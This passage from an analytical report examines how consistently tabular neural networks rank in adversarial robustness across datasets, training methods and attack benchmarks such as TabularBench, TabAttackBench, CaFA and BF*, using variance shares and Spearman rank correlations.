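| LCLD, ordinary | 91% | 2% | 7% |
| LCLD, adversarial | 14% | 35% | 51% |
| URL, ordinary | 87% | 8% | 5% |
| URL, adversarial | 49% | 19% | 31% |
| WIDS, ordinary | 59% | 17% | 24% |
| WIDS, adversarial | 45% | 37% | 18% |

After ordinary training, architecture explains most of the variation on all three datasets. After adversarial training, it is still the largest factor on URL and WIDS, but it explains less than half of the variation.

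On LCLD after adversarial training, the remainder is larger than either factor's share. Some of it must come from particular combinations, such as GOGGLE rows, which help STG and VIME but hurt RLN. The rest may come from chance differences between training runs. TabularBench has only one trained model per combination, so a combination that works well can't be distinguished from a lucky training run. In a standard analysis of variance, which treats the remainder as noise, neither architecture nor augmentation has a statistically significant effect in this setting.

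### Why pretraining is not in the table

Averaging isolates the effect of one factor only if the models differ in that factor and match in the others. TabularBench has no version of VIME without pretraining, so VIME's average can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of the rest of its design.

TabPFN v2 and TabICL can't be compared directly with the networks in the table either, because Djilani and colleagues tested them with at most 10,000 labelled rows, without synthetic data and with different defences. Any of these conditions, or the architecture, could explain a difference in robustness from the other networks.

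Training VIME from random weights in all 14 combinations of training method and added rows would allow the effect of pretraining to be compared with the effects of the other factors.

### Does the order survive adversarial training?

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For n networks without ties,

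ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a network's two ranks. Here is the calculation for the five networks on LCLD, without added rows:

| Network | Rank after ordinary training | Rank after adversarial training | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STG | 1 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| TabTransformer | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| VIME | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| TabNet | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| RLN | 5 | 2 | 3 | 9 |

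The squares add up to 16, so ρ = 1 − 6 × 16 / (5 × 24) = 0.2. The same calculation gives 0.6 on URL and −0.3 on WIDS, where STG falls from first place to last. So a lender or hospital can't rank networks after ordinary training and expect the same order after adversarial training.

With only five networks, these correlations are very imprecise. Two random rankings of five networks would have a correlation of 0.6 or higher about one time in six. Only perfect agreement or a perfect reversal would be significant at the usual 5% level.

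Ranks also treat a gap of 0.2 points the same as a gap of 40 points. After ordinary training on URL, TabNet, RLN and TabTransformer score 11.0%, 10.8% and 8.9%. When Djilani and colleagues attacked the same trained models again, RLN scored higher than TabNet, and TabTransformer and RLN were again nearly tied after adversarial training. With the new scores, the correlation on URL drops from 0.6 to 0.2, while the correlations on LCLD and WIDS stay at 0.2 and −0.3.

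TabNet's collapse after adversarial training also affects the result. Without TabNet, the correlations are 0 on LCLD, 0.8 on URL and −0.4 on WIDS.

The order is more stable if each network is ranked by its average over the augmentation settings rather than by a single model. For the four networks other than TabNet, the rank correlation is then 0.8 on LCLD and URL, and 0.2 on WIDS. The only change on LCLD is that STG and TabTransformer swap first and second place. STG's poor result on LCLD after adversarial training comes from the one model without added rows, and its six other models do much better.

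Averaging reduces the influence of a single unlucky training run, which may be why the rankings agree better. But the averages also include the effect of the added synthetic rows, so they are more useful for a company that is free to add such rows. A company that plans to train only on real rows can learn more from the single-model results.

### From one dataset to another

Someone who has to choose a network for a new table would want to know whether the order carries over from one dataset to the next. These are the rank correlations between datasets for the five networks without added rows:

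| Datasets compared | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| LCLD and URL | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| LCLD and WIDS | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| URL and WIDS | 0.5 | −0.7 |

After ordinary training, all three correlations are positive, but only because STG ranks first each time. Without STG, they fall to −0.2, −0.4 and 0. RLN, for example, is last on LCLD and second on WIDS.

After adversarial training, no architecture is consistently the most robust. TabTransformer leads on LCLD, TabNet on URL and RLN on WIDS. The rankings still disagree when the collapsed TabNets are excluded. From most to least robust, the order on URL is then STG, VIME, TabTransformer, RLN, and the order on WIDS is the reverse.

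Djilani and colleagues add a fourth dataset to this comparison, HELOC, which contains homeowners' credit histories. The conventional networks rank in yet another order on it. After adversarial training, RLN keeps 24.5% robust accuracy, STG 15.1%, VIME 10.2% and TabTransformer 2.4%. TabNet's 100% robust accuracy is meaningless because it puts every row in the attacked class. Djilani and colleagues describe the HELOC results as consistent with those on the other datasets, which may be fair for the foundation models but not for the conventional networks.

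HELOC and LCLD both concern whether borrowers will pay, yet TabTransformer ranks first on LCLD and last on HELOC. TabTransformer and RLN are both much weaker on HELOC than on LCLD, while STG and VIME do badly on both datasets. RLN, the best of these four on HELOC, correctly detects 90.1% of the attacked class before the attack, but CAA overturns almost three-quarters of those detections. TabICL and TabPFN v2 do better under attack, with 40.8% and 35.4%, after AICL defences that use CAA. Well-trained conventional networks therefore beat hardened foundation models on LCLD and WIDS, but not on HELOC.

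The rankings are more stable on the bank data in Simonetto's thesis. STG ranks first and RLN second under both kinds of training, and the correlation between the two orders is 0.7. But after adversarial training without added rows, TabTransformer scores only 10.5% on the bank data, compared with 70.3% on LCLD, so a good result on one lender's data is evidently not enough to recommend a network to another lender.

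STG's first place after ordinary training is the most repeatable result. It leads on LCLD, URL, WIDS and the bank's data, and ties with TabTransformer on CTU. If all five networks were equally good and the datasets were independent, the chance of the same network leading on the first four would be 1 in 125. The results are not fully independent, because they share a research group, an attack and a training procedure, but luck alone is unlikely to explain STG's record.

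It is unclear why the rankings differ between datasets. The datasets differ simultaneously in size, class balance, number of features, constraints and which features an attacker can change. Training on smaller samples of LCLD, or removing the instalment formula from its constraints, would change one property at a time.

### What the error margins cover

Simonetto and colleagues report small standard deviations, which make the comparison look very precise. The standard deviation for the adversarially trained RLN on LCLD, for example, is only 0.1 points.

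But clean accuracy has a standard deviation of zero in every row of the detailed results, so the five seeds changed only the attack. The 0.1 points measure how much RLN's score varies across repeated attacks on the same trained network.

The 2025 study can't fill this gap, because Djilani and colleagues also varied only the attack and reused TabularBench's trained models. The close agreement between the 2025 and 2024 scores doesn't show that a second RLN, trained from different random weights, would also score about 63%.

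Retraining can change a network's robustness even if it barely changes its accuracy. Two networks may classify the same loans correctly but rely on different features, and an attacker may find one set easier to change. Networks with nearly equal AUC differ by tens of points under attack, so the clean results can't rule this out.

If chance differences between training runs caused all the variation that neither architecture nor augmentation explains, the standard deviation between retrained models after adversarial training would be about 15 points on LCLD, 9 on URL and 5 on WIDS. The true figures are probably lower, because some combinations of architecture and augmentation work better than others.

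Even half of those 15 points would make some of the rankings on LCLD unreliable. After adversarial training, TabTransformer leads RLN by 7 points and STG leads VIME by less than 2, so retraining could easily reverse the order of either pair. RLN and VIME are more than 50 points apart, so their order is much less likely to reverse, at least for models without added rows.

Measuring the variation would take little computing time for the attacks. Training STG, RLN, VIME and TabTransformer five times each, with both training methods and on three datasets, would produce 120 models. At three minutes per model, CAA would need about six hours. The spread between the five copies would show which gaps are larger than the random variation between training runs, and whether added rows make robustness more predictable or only raise its average.

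### Comparisons by other teams

*TabAttackBench* compares logistic regression, a plain MLP, TabTransformer and FT-Transformer on 11 datasets. Eight contain only numbers, and three mix numbers and categories. The paper applies five gradient-based attacks from image research and measures how often each one produces a wrong label at budgets from 0.01 to 1.

On the mixed data, the two transformers were the most robust. Attacks required larger budgets to reach the same success rate against them as against logistic regression and the MLP, particularly on the Adult dataset. On Electricity, another mixed dataset, attacks succeeded at high rates against all four models. On the numerical data, logistic regression was consistently the least robust, while the order of the other three varied.

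These results can't confirm or contradict the ranking in TabularBench, because only one network, TabTransformer, has published scores in both benchmarks.

The attacks also differ greatly. *TabAttackBench* does not enforce relations between features, so an altered row can describe an impossible case. Its main budget limits the change to each feature separately instead of the total distance. With that limit set to 0.3, PGD attacks on the MLP moved Adult rows an average Euclidean distance of 4.42, almost nine times what CAA allows. Nearly all the Adult rows that PGD and two similar attacks produced were statistical outliers, so a simple check on incoming data might have caught them.

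Even within the benchmark, the attacks did not always change the four models' inputs in the same way. In Adult, 99 of the 105 columns encode categories. The FGSM and BIM attacks changed almost none of these columns when they targeted the neural networks, but changed 40% to 52% of the category columns in the mixed datasets when they targeted logistic regression. This could make logistic regression look weaker than it is. It could also favour networks that rely heavily on categories, which might help explain the transformers' advantage on Adult.

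One FT-Transformer result also hints at masked gradients. On the BreastCancer dataset, some attacks on this model succeeded less often at larger budgets, which should not happen if an attack works properly. However, the test set has only 114 rows, so a difference of a few rows is enough to change the trend.

CaFA, by Ben-Tov and colleagues, is closer to TabularBench because its attack enforces relations between features, which it extracts from the data. According to Djilani and colleagues, CaFA produced more successful valid attacks in its experiments than earlier methods did, with fewer and smaller changes. That comparison ranks attacks rather than networks, but CaFA's rules would still be useful for ranking networks because they don't depend on the judgement of the people who wrote TabularBench's constraints. However, extracted rules can be too strict, because a pattern that holds for every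 loan in a sample may not be a real limit on borrowers.

Another approach limits what the attack costs instead of how far the row moves. Simonetto and colleagues cite work by Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso that considers both the cost and benefit of changing each feature. For a loan applicant, asking for less money may cost nothing, while paying off a debt could cost thousands of dollars.

A ranking could reverse if it accounted for how hard each feature is to change. Suppose one model approves the applicant only if she lowers the loan amount by 0.6 of its range, and another only if she reduces her debts by 0.3 of their range. With a distance budget of 0.5, she can change the second model's decision but not the first's. If the limit is instead what she can afford, and she can manage with a smaller loan but can't pay off her debts, she can change the first model's decision but not the second's.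 TabularBench's ranking treats changes of the same distance as equally difficult.

An attack that the Luxembourg group did not design gives some evidence that the ranking is stable. BF*, a search attack from earlier work by Kulynych, Kireev and others, ignores relations between features, though Simonetto and colleagues counted any invalid row as a failed attack. On LCLD after ordinary training, it left TabTransformer with 61.1% accuracy, STG with 53.0%, VIME with 52.6%, TabNet with 49.0% and RLN with 38.9%. This is the same order as under CAA except that the top two trade places, a rank correlation of 0.9. But the gaps are much smaller, because BF* misses most of the rows that fool TabTransformer, VIME, TabNet and RLN. On URL, BF* flipped so few predictions that we can learn almost nothing about robustness from its ranking.

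BF* also ran on the same trained networks, under the same distance limit and hand-written rules. The 2026 study by Nassiri and colleagues used its own models and data, but it compared foundation models with XGBoost and found no clear order between them. Neither tests whether STG would still lead if another team trained it. The most direct test would be for another team to train STG, RLN and a plain MLP several times each on new data, then attack them under extracted rules and realistic costs.
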